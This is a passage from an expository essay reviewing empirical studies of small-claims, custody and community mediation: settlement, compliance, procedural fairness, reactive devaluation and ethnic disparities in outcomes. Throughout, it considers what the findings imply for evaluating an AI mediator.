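Researchers can compare cases of similar difficulty, and the community mediation study adjusted for early hostility and past escalation. But this accounts only for difficulty they can measure, and a party may turn stubborn two hours into the session. It is better to choose at random which disputes get the technique. This is hard with human mediators because, as Wissler points out, they can't easily follow a script whatever the parties do and still mediate properly. It should be easier with an AI mediator, which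 researchers can instruct to recommend a figure in a random half of disputes and not in the rest.

### The Maryland studies

Most of this research relies on what mediators or parties remember. For the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), researchers instead observed the sessions. They recruited people in Baltimore and three Maryland counties who had just agreed to mediate a small civil case, such as a debt or a dispute with a landlord. The parties filled in a questionnaire before the session and another after the court had finished with the case.

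During the session, observers sorted what the mediator said and did into categories, such as asking a party for a solution or predicting what a judge would do. The observers trained until they agreed at least 80% of the time, and the team checked them again after six months. The researchers worked out what share of the mediator's behaviour fell into each category, and used statistics to group the categories that tended to occur together. As in the office's other study of small civil cases, they telephoned the parties after a little over four months on average and checked the court file after a year. Their analysis adjusted for how complex the case was and how hostile the parties were.

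Drawing out the parties' own solutions was the only group of mediator behaviours linked to reaching an agreement. When mediators did more of it, the parties felt less pressured and were less likely to return to court within the year to enforce the outcome, but they were no more satisfied with the outcome at the follow-up call. The link with settlement is partly circular, because the observers' rules included summarising what the parties had agreed, and even handing them the written agreement, in this technique. A session that ends in a deal will therefore contain more of it, whatever produced the deal.

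Mediators who offered their own opinions and solutions settled no more cases than others. The parties seemed not to mind on the day, but months later, those whose mediators had done more of this were less satisfied with the outcome, less likely to think it was working and less likely to recommend the process.

The opinions themselves may not be to blame, because the later analysis used a slightly different group of behaviours that also included legal predictions and failing to ask the parties for their ideas. The follow-up also included people who had failed to settle and whose case a judge then decided, so their dissatisfaction may be with the verdict rather than with an agreement.

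The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts found that reaching an agreement made people happier with the process and the outcome on the day, but it found no statistically significant effect at the follow-up call. Fewer people answered that call, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Time in caucus had no effect on settlement either. Parties who spent more of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the outcome, and were less satisfied on the day. They were also more likely to return to court within the year to enforce the outcome. Resolution Systems Institute concluded from this study and its companion on custody disputes that more caucusing leads to poorer outcomes. That may be right, but mediators also separate people when a joint session is going badly, and adjusting for hostility before the session doesn't account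 for that.

*What Works in Child Access Mediation* (Charkoudian, 2016) is the companion study. Maryland judges must send every contested custody case to mediation unless there is abuse, according to the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, so these parents had less choice about attending. As in the small civil cases, parties settled more often when the mediator drew out their own solutions, and caucusing made no difference to settlement. Parents who spent longer in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had listened without judging and had not taken sides, but less likely to think they could work with the other parent. Mediators who told parents how to behave or took one parent's side settled no more cases, and the parents in those cases later filed more hostile motions against each other.

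The custody study also found that cases were less likely to settle when mediators spent more of the session reflecting back the parents' feelings and what mattered to them, although the agreements reached in those cases fitted the family more closely. Six months later, Wissler reports, parents whose mediators had done this were more likely to say that they could talk to each other and act as a team, and that their children were doing well. A court that judged its mediators by settlement rate would have discouraged this approach. The parents were no more satisfied with the final custody arrangement, though, so the approach seems to have helped their relationship more than it improved the terms.

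## Whether human-mediated agreements last

An agreement can fail after both parties sign it. The homeowner may never pay the $4,000, or the builder may go back to court within the year. Much of the debate over whether mediation makes this less likely goes back to McEwen and Maiman, who found that defendants in Maine's small claims courts paid mediated debts far more reliably than debts a judge imposed.

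### Payment in Maine

The programme began in 1977, when a group of humanities academics learned the basics of dispute resolution and offered to mediate in Maine's busiest small claims court. The state's small claims courts heard claims of up to $800. A session usually lasted 20 to 40 minutes, and the mediators rarely met either party alone. About 35% of sessions ended without an agreement, and those cases went to a judge.

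McEwen and Maiman drew 403 contested cases from six courts. According to Resolution Systems Institute, three of the courts had mediation programmes and three did not. The researchers interviewed at least one party in 97% of the cases, usually four to eight weeks after the hearing. They telephoned again six to eighteen months after the hearing about debts that were still open. In 316 of the cases, the defendant ended up owing something, nearly always money.

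| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full by first interview | Paid in full by follow-up | Paid nothing by follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | 114 | 72.8% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Agreement the parties reached alone | 29 | 37.9% | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after failed mediation | 36 | 55.6% | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 35.0% | 44.5% | 35.0% |

Defendants were nearly twice as likely to pay in full after a mediated agreement as after a judgment without mediation, and only a fifth as likely to pay nothing. Businesses, landlords and public bodies paid more reliably than individuals, but the type of defendant doesn't explain the difference, because both groups paid in full more often after mediation. Among individuals, 73% paid in full after a mediated agreement and 36% after a judgment. Among businesses and other organisations, the figures were 90%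 and 59%.

Mediated debts were also smaller. The average mediated settlement was 55% of the original claim, while judges who found for the plaintiff awarded 80% on average. A plaintiff with a $500 claim would get a promise of $275 in mediation or a judgment for $400. Counting only payments from defendants who paid in full, the promise was worth about $222 (0.807 × 275) and the judgment about $178 (0.445 × 400). This estimate is rough because it ignores partial payments and assumes people were as likely to pay a large debt as a small one. But it suggests that a plaintiff who gave up 45% of the claim in mediation was not necessarily worse off a year later.

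### Why the defendants paid

McEwen and Maiman think that people feel more bound by an agreement they could have refused than by an order. Breaking it would mean going back on their word, which is embarrassing and conflicts with how they see themselves. A defendant may also feel obliged to do something in return when the plaintiff has just accepted less than the full claim. In 14 cases, the plaintiff also had to do something for the defendant, such as fix a faulty swimming pool, and all 14 defendants paid in full. The parties had agreed to this themselves in 12 of those cases. This is a good sign for the deal in which the builder repairs the shower, though 14 cases are very few.

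A less psychological reason is that many defendants paid on the spot. The parties arranged immediate payment in 35% of the cases they settled, with or without a mediator, while judges arranged it in 9% of the cases they decided. Nearly all of those defendants paid. Without these cases, 61% of defendants who had settled paid in full, compared with 44% of those under a judgment, which reduces the gap from 26 percentage points to 17. A defendant who pays before leaving the courthouse has complied, but has had no time to break the agreement or regret it. An AI mediator could raise its compliance rate considerably just by asking whether the homeowner can pay that day.

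Instalments were less reliable. When the parties had agreed on a payment schedule, only 31% of defendants had paid in full by the last interview, and another 53% had paid part. Some of these people weren't late, because their final payment wasn't due yet. McEwen and Maiman suspect that others no longer had the goodwill, or the money, that they had when they made the agreement.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of consent from differences in the defendants, debts and payment terms. In a typical case, having a judgment instead of an agreement lowered the chance that the defendant would pay anything by about 11 percentage points. But among defendants who had paid something, consent made no statistically significant difference to whether they paid the rest.

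The agreements that parties reached on their own don't fit this explanation well. Those defendants had also consented, yet only 48% had paid in full by the follow-up. There were only 29 of them, and some of the 38% who had paid part may have been partway through a payment schedule. Still, the mediator probably contributed something besides the chance to consent, perhaps by witnessing the promise or by getting the parties to agree on how and when the money would be paid.

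### Paying for a deal that seems unfair

The Maine interviewers also asked defendants whether the outcome was fair. Of those who had settled, 52% called it fair, 28% called it unfair, and the rest gave no answer. Of those who had a judgment, 33% called it fair and 46% unfair. Most defendants answered several weeks after the hearing, so their answers are closer to later endorsement than a form filled in at the courthouse would be, although a person can think a deal unfair and still prefer it to a trial.

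By the follow-up, 75% of the defendants who thought their settlement unfair had paid it in full, compared with 83% of those who thought it fair. Full payment is therefore very weak evidence of what a defendant thinks of the deal. If an AI mediator's vendor reported that 80% of users had paid in full, a quarter or more of those users might still consider the terms unfair.

Plaintiffs had doubts too. One who accepted an unfair settlement told the interviewers, "By then I was worn down; I was tired of it." A defendant agreed in order to catch a plane. These people had consented in McEwen and Maiman's sense, and their cases would count as successes by any measure of compliance.

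### Vidmar's objection

Neil Vidmar, who studied small claims in Ontario, offered a different explanation. Suppose the builder claims $6,000 and the homeowner admits owing $3,000 from the start. The homeowner is then more likely to settle, as Vidmar's figures showed, and also more likely to pay, having accepted part of the debt before mediation. If such homeowners make up a larger share of those who settle in mediation than of those who go to judgment, the people who settled will pay more of what they owe even if mediation has no effect.

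In Ontario, 74% of cases in which the defendant admitted part of the claim settled in mediation, compared with 51% of cases in which the defendant denied it all. Wissler found a similar imbalance in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, a later study of four Boston-area courts based on interviews with people from 221 cases six to twelve weeks after their court date. In cases that went straight to trial, 89% of defendants had denied owing anything, compared with 45% in cases that settled in mediation. Comparing mediated settlements with trial judgments without adjusting for this difference would be misleading.

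The Maine researchers, McEwen and Maiman (1986), replied in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome* by dividing Vidmar's cases according to what the defendant had admitted. They counted anyone who had paid at least part of the debt, because Vidmar had not reported how many paid in full.

| Ontario defendants | Paid something after mediation | Paid something after trial |
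|---|---|---|
| Admitted part of the claim | 93% (of 30) | 84% (of 17) |
| Denied the whole claim | 100% (of 8) | 48% (of 29) |
| Both groups | 95% (of 38) | 61% (of 46) |

Mediated cases still have the higher payment rate in both rows, so admitted liability explains only part of the difference. If the tried cases had contained the same mix of defendants as the mediated ones, about 76% of them would have involved some payment, and the gap would have fallen from 34 percentage points to 18 or 19. Roughly half of mediation's apparent benefit in Ontario therefore came from the kinds of case that settled. This estimate depends on only eight mediated defendants who had denied everything.

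The Maine study had recorded which defendants did not contest the debt at all, but not which ones admitted part of it. The 9% who did not contest the debt were no more likely than others to pay. McEwen and Maiman added that their analysis had adjusted for whether defendants thought the outcome fair. They argued that this indirectly covered Vidmar's point, since someone who admits a debt should think it fair to pay it. The adjustment covers only part of the point, because a homeowner who admits owing $3,000 may think it very unfair to have to pay $4,000, yet still be more willing to pay than someone who admits nothing.

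In both places, among defendants who paid, those who had gone through mediation were more likely than those who had gone to trial to pay before the creditor took further legal action. In Ontario, this was true whether or not the defendant had admitted liability. This is probably the best evidence for McEwen and Maiman's side of the debate, because a debtor who waits for a court to seize their wages has only technically complied.

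In *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, Vidmar (1987) replied that the 1986 reanalysis had wrongly excluded cases that settled soon after the mediation hearing, nearly always following a suggestion made there. With those cases included, what the defendant had admitted was a slightly better predictor of compromise than whether the case was mediated or tried. Vidmar withdrew an earlier claim that the effect of case type "dwarfed" that of the procedure, and now claimed only that it was larger.

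That correction concerned compromise. On payment, Vidmar concluded that neither study could settle the question, because the Ontario sample was too small and the Maine sample lacked the necessary information about liability.

Vidmar also questioned whether mediation worked because the parties consented. The Ontario team watched 204 mediation hearings and 73 trials. The mediators hinted to defendants that they had better pay and mentioned what could happen if they didn't, while the judges decided who owed what and never discussed payment. If the hints, rather than consent, got defendants to pay, then defendants were responding to authority, and a judge could get some of the same benefit by spending two more minutes on each case. This explanation may fit Ontario better than Maine, because Ontario's mediators behaved more like judges than Maine's mediators did, and some people without lawyers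 addressed them as "Your Honor".

### Defendants who had no choice

The Maine data allow a better comparison than the one that started the argument, because some parties did not choose between mediation and trial. Some judges sent every contested case to mediation without asking the parties. On other days, or in other courts, no mediator was available and everyone went to trial. McEwen and Maiman asked people whether they had been given a choice, and in about two-fifths of the cases they said they had not.

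Having a choice of procedure made little difference to whether defendants paid in full. Among those who settled in mediation, 82% of defendants who had chosen it paid in full, compared with 78% of those who had been sent there. Among those who went to trial, 45% paid in full when mediation had been possible and 44% when it had not. This suggests that the higher payment rate after mediation was not simply due to more cooperative people choosing it.

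This check still does not account for the second choice, whether to settle once mediation has begun. Including failed mediations accounts for it, for the same reason that a trial should count all disputes and not only the settled ones.

| Cases in which the parties felt they had no choice | Cases | Defendant paid in full by follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to mediation and settled | 41 | 32 (78%) |
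| Sent to mediation, failed to settle, then judged | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Everyone sent to mediation | 56 | 42 (75%) |
| Sent straight to trial | 73 | 32 (44%) |

The difference is still 31 percentage points, far more than chance would usually produce with groups of this size. This also resolves much of Vidmar's objection. Defendants who admitted part of the debt may well have settled more often, but that could explain a gap between everyone sent to mediation and everyone sent to trial only if the courts also sent those defendants to mediation more often. McEwen and Maiman saw little sign of that. The judges they observed seemed mainly to be trying to get through a crowded list, though at least one made a real effort to pick suitable cases.

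Assignment was not random, however. The courts differed, and people may misremember whether they had a choice. The table also omits defendants who owed nothing, who may have been more common after trials than after mediations. The mediated debts were also smaller, which may explain some of the difference, since smaller debts are easier to pay.

Even allowing for the dispute, small claims mediation probably did get more debts paid, by a margin that varied with the court and the case. The reasons are much less certain. Consent, smaller debts, payment on the spot and pressure from the mediator could all have contributed, and an AI mediator would reproduce some of these more easily than others. It can draw up a payment schedule as well as anyone, but the evidence from Maine and Ontario doesn't show whether a homeowner would feel as bound by a promise witnessed by a program as by one witnessed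 by a person.

The benefit probably also varies from place to place. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, reviews earlier research and reports compliance rates for mediated agreements ranging from 59% to 93%. It also reports that Wissler's Boston study found compliance only "marginally greater" after mediation than after trial. The Boston mediators worked much like those in Maine, so their style probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

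### The Maryland comparison

Charkoudian and colleagues describe the study that the Administrative Office of the Courts ran in Maryland, which drew its comparison cases from days when no mediator was on duty. In Baltimore, the researchers suspended mediation on Wednesday afternoons. In Montgomery County, they suspended it for small claims throughout October 2013 and on about half the court days in November and December.

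The calendar determined who could mediate, so describing mediation as offered at random, as Resolution Systems Institute's summary does, is too generous. Still, the cases heard on a Wednesday were not unusual, and the parties could not choose their day based on whether they wanted a mediator.

The study covered 197 cases, 96 with mediation or a similar settlement conference and 101 without. The researchers surveyed 461 people, including some lawyers and supporters, before and after the session or trial, and 166 of them also answered the follow-up call.

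The study included only cases where both sides turned up and agreed to take part in the research. The researchers could not observe three mediations that needed an interpreter, or five with too many people for the room. In Montgomery County, they also excluded from the comparison group claims about car accidents, injuries where the parties disputed liability, and cases whose papers mentioned weapons, violence or mental illness.

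The most important exclusion was of people who refused mediation. The researchers dropped these cases on days with a mediator, but on other days nobody was offered mediation, so people who would have refused stayed in the comparison group. If those people were angrier or less willing to compromise, as seems likely, the comparison makes mediation look better than it is. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, including some in attitude, but they couldn't identify who in the comparison group would have refused.

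The parties reached an agreement in 53% of the mediated cases and 16% of the others. This effect is much larger than the small average effect that Department of Justice Canada found when it pooled studies of civil mediation, perhaps because the parties here were about to go before a judge and had no time left to settle on their own.

At the follow-up call, people who had been through mediation gave more positive answers to a group of questions about whether the dispute was resolved, whether the outcome was working, and how satisfied they were with the outcome and the courts. The difference appeared whether or not they had reached an agreement, but it was slightly larger for those who had. Mediation participants also thought better of the other party and of their relationship than they had before the hearing.

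These answers come closer to measuring later endorsement than most mediation research does, but people can be satisfied with the courts without being willing to sign the same agreement again. The statistical analysis of this group of questions also used only 111 people. Most of the people who had not mediated were living with a judge's verdict, which one side had usually lost. When the same office compared mediated cases with one another, reaching an agreement had no clear effect on satisfaction at the follow-up call. The Maryland results therefore suggest that people are happier months after mediation than after a trial, but they are much weaker evidence that the agreement itself is the reason.

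According to Charkoudian and colleagues, court records show that a case settled in mediation had a 21% chance of returning to court within the year for enforcement or an appeal, compared with 42% for all other cases, after adjusting for other differences. This is not clear evidence of a benefit, because the other cases include failed mediations. The comparison is once again between cases that settled and cases that mostly did not.

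A court deciding whether to offer mediation needs to know what happens to everyone who tries it. The researchers could not tell whether cases that failed to settle in mediation did better or worse than unsettled cases in the comparison group. If the cases that failed to settle in mediation returned to court 42% of the time, like the rest, the mediation group as a whole would return about 31% of the time (0.53 × 21% + 0.47 × 42%). With only about a hundred cases on each side, that improvement of 11 percentage points over 42% could easily be due to chance.

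The study also had too few private settlements to show whether a mediator makes an agreement more likely to last. Only 15 comparison cases in this analysis had settled in the hallway without help, and they were not clearly more or less likely to return to court than other cases. If the builder and the homeowner were already close to a deal, the comparison between mediated and private settlements would matter most to them.

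### Neighbours and parents

Debts are a limited test of whether agreements last, because the parties need no further contact once the homeowner has paid, whereas neighbours who have agreed about noise have to keep the agreement every evening. Pruitt, Peirce and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, studied disputes like the neighbours' at community mediation centres in New York State. They interviewed the parties again four to eight months later about whether people were keeping to the agreement, whether relations had improved and whether new problems had come up.

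Neither how good the agreement looked on the day nor how satisfied the parties were with it predicted long-term success. Success was more common when the parties had worked on the problem together during the session and felt that the process had been fair. All the cases went through mediation, so the study cannot show whether mediation did better than a court would have. The parties were also not randomly assigned to cooperate, so those who did may have been likely to get along anyway. For anyone testing an AI mediator, the finding about satisfaction is more useful, because most experiments measure only how satisfied the parties are on the day.

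*Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* (Emery, Laumann-Billings and colleagues, 2001), which has the strongest design, followed up families of separated parents twelve years after researchers had randomly assigned them either to try mediation or to continue towards a court hearing over custody.

After twelve years, parents who lived apart from their children saw them more and had more say in raising them if they had been in the mediation group than if they had gone to court. This had not led to more conflict between the parents. Fathers in both groups had become less satisfied over time, but those who had mediated were still much more satisfied than those who had gone to court. Mothers' satisfaction differed little between the groups.

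The families in the mediation group had also changed their children's living arrangements more often over the years. Emery and colleagues thought most of the changes showed parents cooperating and adapting as their children grew up, but a researcher who measured only durability would have counted them against mediation.

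## When parties judge a mediation fair

Pruitt and colleagues studied neighbour disputes in New York and found that long-term success was more common when the parties had felt that the process was fair. Procedural fairness, which is how fair people find the handling of a dispute rather than its result, is easy to ask about on the day of the mediation. If it reliably predicted later endorsement, a court could evaluate an AI mediator without contacting the parties six months later. But people may call a process fair for reasons that have little to do with the agreement they reached.

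### Why people want to be heard

People tend to call a process fair when they could tell their side of the story, someone listened, nobody was rude to them and the person in charge didn't take sides. Researchers call the chance to speak *voice*, and they have long disagreed about why it matters so much.

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over which facts and arguments come out. Whether they won or lost, people in their mock disputes preferred a hearing in which each side presented its own case to one in which the decision-maker ran the investigation. Thibaut and Walker argued that people who have to leave a decision to someone else want to control what that person hears because this gives them a better chance of a good result.

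In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that this was only part of the explanation, and that people also read their treatment as a sign of their standing in a group they care about. Suppose the builder wants to explain that the tiles arrived three weeks late. Thibaut and Walker would say the builder hopes this will raise the price. Lind and Tyler would add that the builder wants the court to treat local tradespeople as worth listening to, and would resent being cut short even if the price came out the same.

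Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested the two accounts against each other in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Students had to draw up class timetables, and an experimenter set a target for how many they should complete. One group was told the target and had no say in it. A second group could give their opinion before the experimenter decided. A third could do so only after the experimenter had announced the decision, when their opinion could no longer change it.

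The students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, which fits Thibaut and Walker's account. But those who spoke too late to affect the decision still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, and the students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Later research is consistent with this. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people assessed their own written assignments after researchers promised them varying amounts of influence over the final evaluation. Those who appreciated the chance to comment tended to find the process and result fairer.

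Fairness ratings are hard to use as evidence because a mediator can probably raise them without changing what it proposes. An AI mediator could let the builder type for an hour, summarise every complaint accurately, and then propose the figure it would have proposed anyway. The builder would probably rate it as fairer than a mediator that proposed the same figure immediately.

These theories come mostly from research on people who decide for others, such as judges and managers. A mediator doesn't decide the outcome, so the parties should have control over both the process and the decision. It is also unclear how much people infer about their standing from a program's courtesy. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak varied with characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. Parties may therefore value being heard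 by a program less than being heard by a person, though those who expect a person to be prejudiced may value it more.

### Process and settlement in Boston

People who settle in mediation may rate it well because of the process, or simply because the dispute is over. The Boston small claims study can partly separate these explanations. Wissler interviewed 281 people and sorted their cases into three groups: 72 settled in mediation, 53 went to trial after mediation failed, and 96 went to trial without mediation. People whose mediation failed dealt with both a mediator and a judge in the same dispute, and rated each.

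| Share who agreed | Settled in mediation | Mediation failed: view of the mediation | Mediation failed: view of the trial | Trial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The process was fair | 77% | 76% | 56% | 62% |
| Satisfied with the process | 79% | 60% | 42% | 61% |
| Could tell their story their own way | 76% | 79% | 53% | 60% |
| The session was thorough | 80% | 64% | 41% | 56% |
| The mediator or judge was neutral | 84% | 85% | 67% | 74% |

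Settling made almost no difference to whether people thought the mediation fair (77% against 76%). Among people whose mediation failed, the share who thought it fair was 20 percentage points higher than the share who thought the trial that followed fair. The same people judged both procedures, so differences in temperament can't explain the gap.

Satisfaction depended more on settling than fairness ratings did. It was 19 points higher among people who settled than among those whose mediation failed. People whose mediation failed were still 18 points more satisfied with it than with their trial. On these figures, about half of mediation's advantage in satisfaction comes from the process and half from reaching a deal. An AI mediator with a high settlement rate could therefore get better satisfaction scores than a rival without treating anyone better. Fairness ratings seem less vulnerable to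 this problem.

People who settled also came to see their opponent less negatively, while those whose mediation failed came to see theirs somewhat more negatively.

But part of mediation's advantage in the table may come from sparing people a defeat rather than from the process itself. Unlike a failed mediation, a trial usually has a loser, and people who lose tend to think badly of the procedure. In Wissler's study, only people whose outcome was closer to what their opponent had wanted rated mediation above trial. Losing in mediation may also be milder, since 74% of verdicts in the trial-only group gave the plaintiff everything or nothing, compared with 53% of mediated agreements.

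The benefit also depended on whether the defendant admitted owing anything. Among defendants who admitted owing part of the claim, those who mediated thought the process much fairer than those who went to trial did. There was no clear difference among defendants who denied owing anything. Wissler suggests that a defendant who admits part of a debt wants to explain why they don't owe all of it, and a fifteen-minute trial about who is right gives them little chance to do so. The homeowner who thinks the builder's work is worth $3,000, not $6,000, is in this position. These comparisons involve only a few dozen defendants, though.

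The trial-only group is the least reliable part of the study. About 60% of the people who had mediated completed an interview. In the trial-only group, 36% did in two of the courts and 16% in the other two, where Wissler had to ask for consent by post. Wissler argues that the effort of returning a form explains most of the difference. Readers who doubt this explanation can ignore the last column of the table, because the comparison within the middle group doesn't depend on it.

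The most important result for later endorsement is that people who settled were not significantly more likely than those who only had a trial to think the outcome fair and satisfying (57% against 48%). Yet they were more likely to say that small claims courts are generally fair (62% against 44%). This matches Lind and Tyler's conclusion from earlier research that fair treatment has an especially strong effect on what people think of an authority, as opposed to a particular result.

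Wissler's other analyses support this reading. People's descriptions of the session, such as whether it was thorough and open, accounted for 65% of the variation in their ratings of the process and 46% in their ratings of the outcome. Measures of the outcome accounted for 30% and 74%, respectively. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets of measures overlap. The share of the claim that changed hands mattered much less than whether the result was better than the person had expected or closer to what the opponent wanted. Defendants' fairness ratings did not significantly predict whether they paid.

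People also gave all these answers in one telephone call, weeks after their court date. Someone who was pleased with the result may have remembered the session as more thorough than it was, which would exaggerate the importance of the process.

### Who makes the proposal

The source of a proposal can affect what people think of its terms. If the homeowner offers $3,800, the builder may think the price is worse than if the mediator had suggested it. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a compromise once it has been offered, especially by an adversary.

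Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes a late Cold War experiment in which researchers asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with only 44% of those told that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The figure was 80% among those told that it came from unnamed policy analysts, so the plan got nearly as much approval when it came from a neutral party as when it came from the Americans' own president.

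Reactive devaluation depends on whom people regard as an opponent. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Jewish "hawks" in Israel, but not Jewish "doves", thought a proposal relatively bad for their own people when the researchers attributed it to Israel's dovish government.

Some of this discounting is sensible. The homeowner knows what they can afford, so when they offer $3,800, the builder has reason to think they may pay more. The builder has less reason to think so when a mediator proposes the figure, at least if the mediator hasn't yet met the homeowner in caucus. The rest of the discounting is probably dislike or suspicion, and it can cause an impasse that helps nobody. If the builder would refuse $3,800 from the homeowner but accept it from the mediator, the mediator's proposal leaves the builder $800 better off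 than walking away.

But the builder would also be less suspicious of a bad figure if it came from the mediator, a concern the American Bar Association has raised about false statements by mediators. The builder may accept $3,100 more readily, and think it fairer, if the mediator suggests it than if the homeowner does.

Parties may also judge a neutral mediator unfair. According to Bland and Ross, people in a conflict tend to assume that they see the situation as it is, so they expect an impartial outsider to agree with them and suspect bias when the outsider doesn't. A proposal of $4,000 could convince the builder that the mediator favours homeowners, and the homeowner that it favours builders. In their work on Northern Ireland and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Bland and Ross also saw that weaker parties may respond coolly to a trade proposed by a powerful third party, even if the trade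 would improve their position. A small contractor facing a large company may react the same way to a program that the company pays for.

### Satisfaction and money in New Mexico

In Boston, most people who settled thought the process was fair, but nobody knew whether some groups were getting worse deals. LaFree and Rack looked for such differences in small claims cases from Albuquerque in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996). The court handled claims of up to $5,000, and volunteers, usually in pairs, mediated some of them. They were trained not to give opinions on settlements or on what a judge might do.

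For each case with a monetary outcome, LaFree and Rack calculated the amount awarded or agreed on as a fraction of the amount claimed. They compared minority claimants, 88% of whom were Hispanic, with Anglo claimants ("Anglo" is the local term for non-Hispanic whites).

| Claimant | Average share of the claim received at trial | Average share received in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 74% | 71% |
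| Anglo women | 60% | 69% |
| Minority men | 55% | 40% |
| Minority women | 65% | 46% |

Much of this gap reflects the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more likely to be collecting business debts or to have a lawyer, and such claimants tend to recover more. After LaFree and Rack adjusted for these and other features of the case, they found no statistically significant ethnic or gender difference at trial. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 percentage points less of their claim than Anglo men. Minority women received 15 points less, a difference that could be due to chance but became statistically significant when the researchers subtracted what the defendant had already admitted owing.

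The adjustment can't rule out differences in how strong the claims were. But the results also varied with who was mediating.

| Mediators | Anglo claimants received | Minority claimants received |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anglo | 72% (of 46 claims) | 37% (of 18) |
| One Anglo, one minority | 76% (of 32) | 41% (of 14) |
| Two minority | 61% (of 27) | 50% (of 16) |

With two minority mediators, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. It narrowed because Anglo claimants received less and minority claimants received more. The groups are small, and LaFree and Rack don't report assigning the mediators to cases at random. Their finding that minority women received only 6% of their claims when both mediators were women is based on six cases.

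LaFree and Rack think several things contributed. Defendants made fewer concessions to minority claimants. Anglo mediators seemed to treat an Anglo claimant's demand for money as fixed and a minority claimant's as open to other solutions. In one case, a Hispanic man had witnesses to vandalism by Anglo neighbours, who had admitted most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators called him "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours clarify what they wanted. Minority claimants also dropped their claims more often (17% against 6%) and settled for something other than money more often (26% against 13%).

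*MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), the original report on the same cases, found that minority claimants were more likely than others to be satisfied with the mediation process. Minority women were the most satisfied, although they tended to receive less as claimants and pay more as defendants. White women, who paid less in mediation, were the least satisfied. A court that relied on satisfaction forms would have missed these differences in outcome and concluded that its mediators were serving minority women especially well.

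In questionnaires the researchers sent six months later, defendants who had mediated were more satisfied with the outcome than those who had gone to trial, while claimants were equally satisfied either way. These answers are close to a measure of later endorsement, but a claimant who had accepted too little could still be satisfied.

### How far to trust the parties' judgment

One objection is that money is the wrong standard for these cases. LaFree and Rack excluded mainly non-monetary settlements from their calculation because they couldn't put a price on them. They also found that minority claimants were more satisfied with these settlements than with monetary ones. They suggest that family and community relationships matter more in Hispanic culture. If so, a claimant may reasonably give up $300 to stay on good terms with a neighbour, and a researcher who calls this a loss is replacing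 the claimant's priorities with their own.

Wissler makes the related argument that only the parties can judge whether they got to say what they needed to, because only they know what that was. An observer of the quarrel over the orange can't tell who did well without knowing why each person wanted it. Choosing a standard for outside observers is also difficult. Personal characteristics such as age, income and previous experience of the court accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in the Boston ratings, so the ratings did not just reflect who the parties were.

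However, Wissler notes that people can be satisfied with a process that let them tell their story even if the result was unjust. Their satisfaction may also reflect low expectations, or not knowing what they were entitled to. The Albuquerque mediators avoided giving opinions about what a judge might do, so claimants without a lawyer may have had little idea what their claims were worth.

In one Albuquerque case, a Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business sued an Anglo businessman over a damaged silver belt buckle, and they settled without any payment. She told the researchers that she was "not happy with it" but had not felt comfortable confronting him. She still reported being "very satisfied" with the outcome. Perhaps she cared more about avoiding a confrontation than about being paid for the buckle, or perhaps the mediation should have made it easier for her to ask for the money.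 A researcher couldn't tell which from her rating, and would have to ask what she gave up, why, and whether she would do so again if someone else could ask for the money on her behalf.

An AI mediator might help with this, because she could have stated her demand privately and let the program pass it on to him. But the program might also take her reluctance as a sign that she didn't care about the money, as some of the human mediators seem to have done.

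It therefore seems right to trust the parties on whether they had a chance to speak, whether the mediator understood them and whether they felt pressured. They are less reliable judges of whether the terms were good, although telling them beforehand what a court would probably award should help.

Even a well-informed party can't detect a bias that shows up only across many disputes. A claimant who asks for $1,000 and receives $370 knows that the mediator was polite and that the other side wouldn't go higher, but not that the same mediators usually get $720 for people with a different surname. Claimants with either surname could honestly call their mediation fair, both right afterward and a year later.

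## What online dispute resolution platforms show

Online platforms can handle thousands of disputes and store every offer and message, which should make it easier to detect a bias that appears only across many disputes, like the one LaFree and Rack found in Albuquerque. Researchers have used such records to study why some disputes settle and others don't, but they have rarely asked the parties later whether they would make the same agreement again. Platforms therefore mostly provide evidence about what happens before parties could endorse an agreement, especially whether the other side takes part at all and how people bargain when software sets the rules.

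### From complaint to decision

Suppose the builder takes the unpaid bill to a platform. The program first asks simple questions, then explains the relevant law and perhaps supplies a template for a letter to the homeowner. If the letter doesn't work, the builder files a claim, and the platform emails the homeowner an invitation to register. The two then exchange offers in something like a chatroom. They don't have to be online at the same time, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* points out, so the homeowner can reply at midnight. If they get stuck, they can ask for a human mediator. If that fails too, someone with the power to decide the claim does so.

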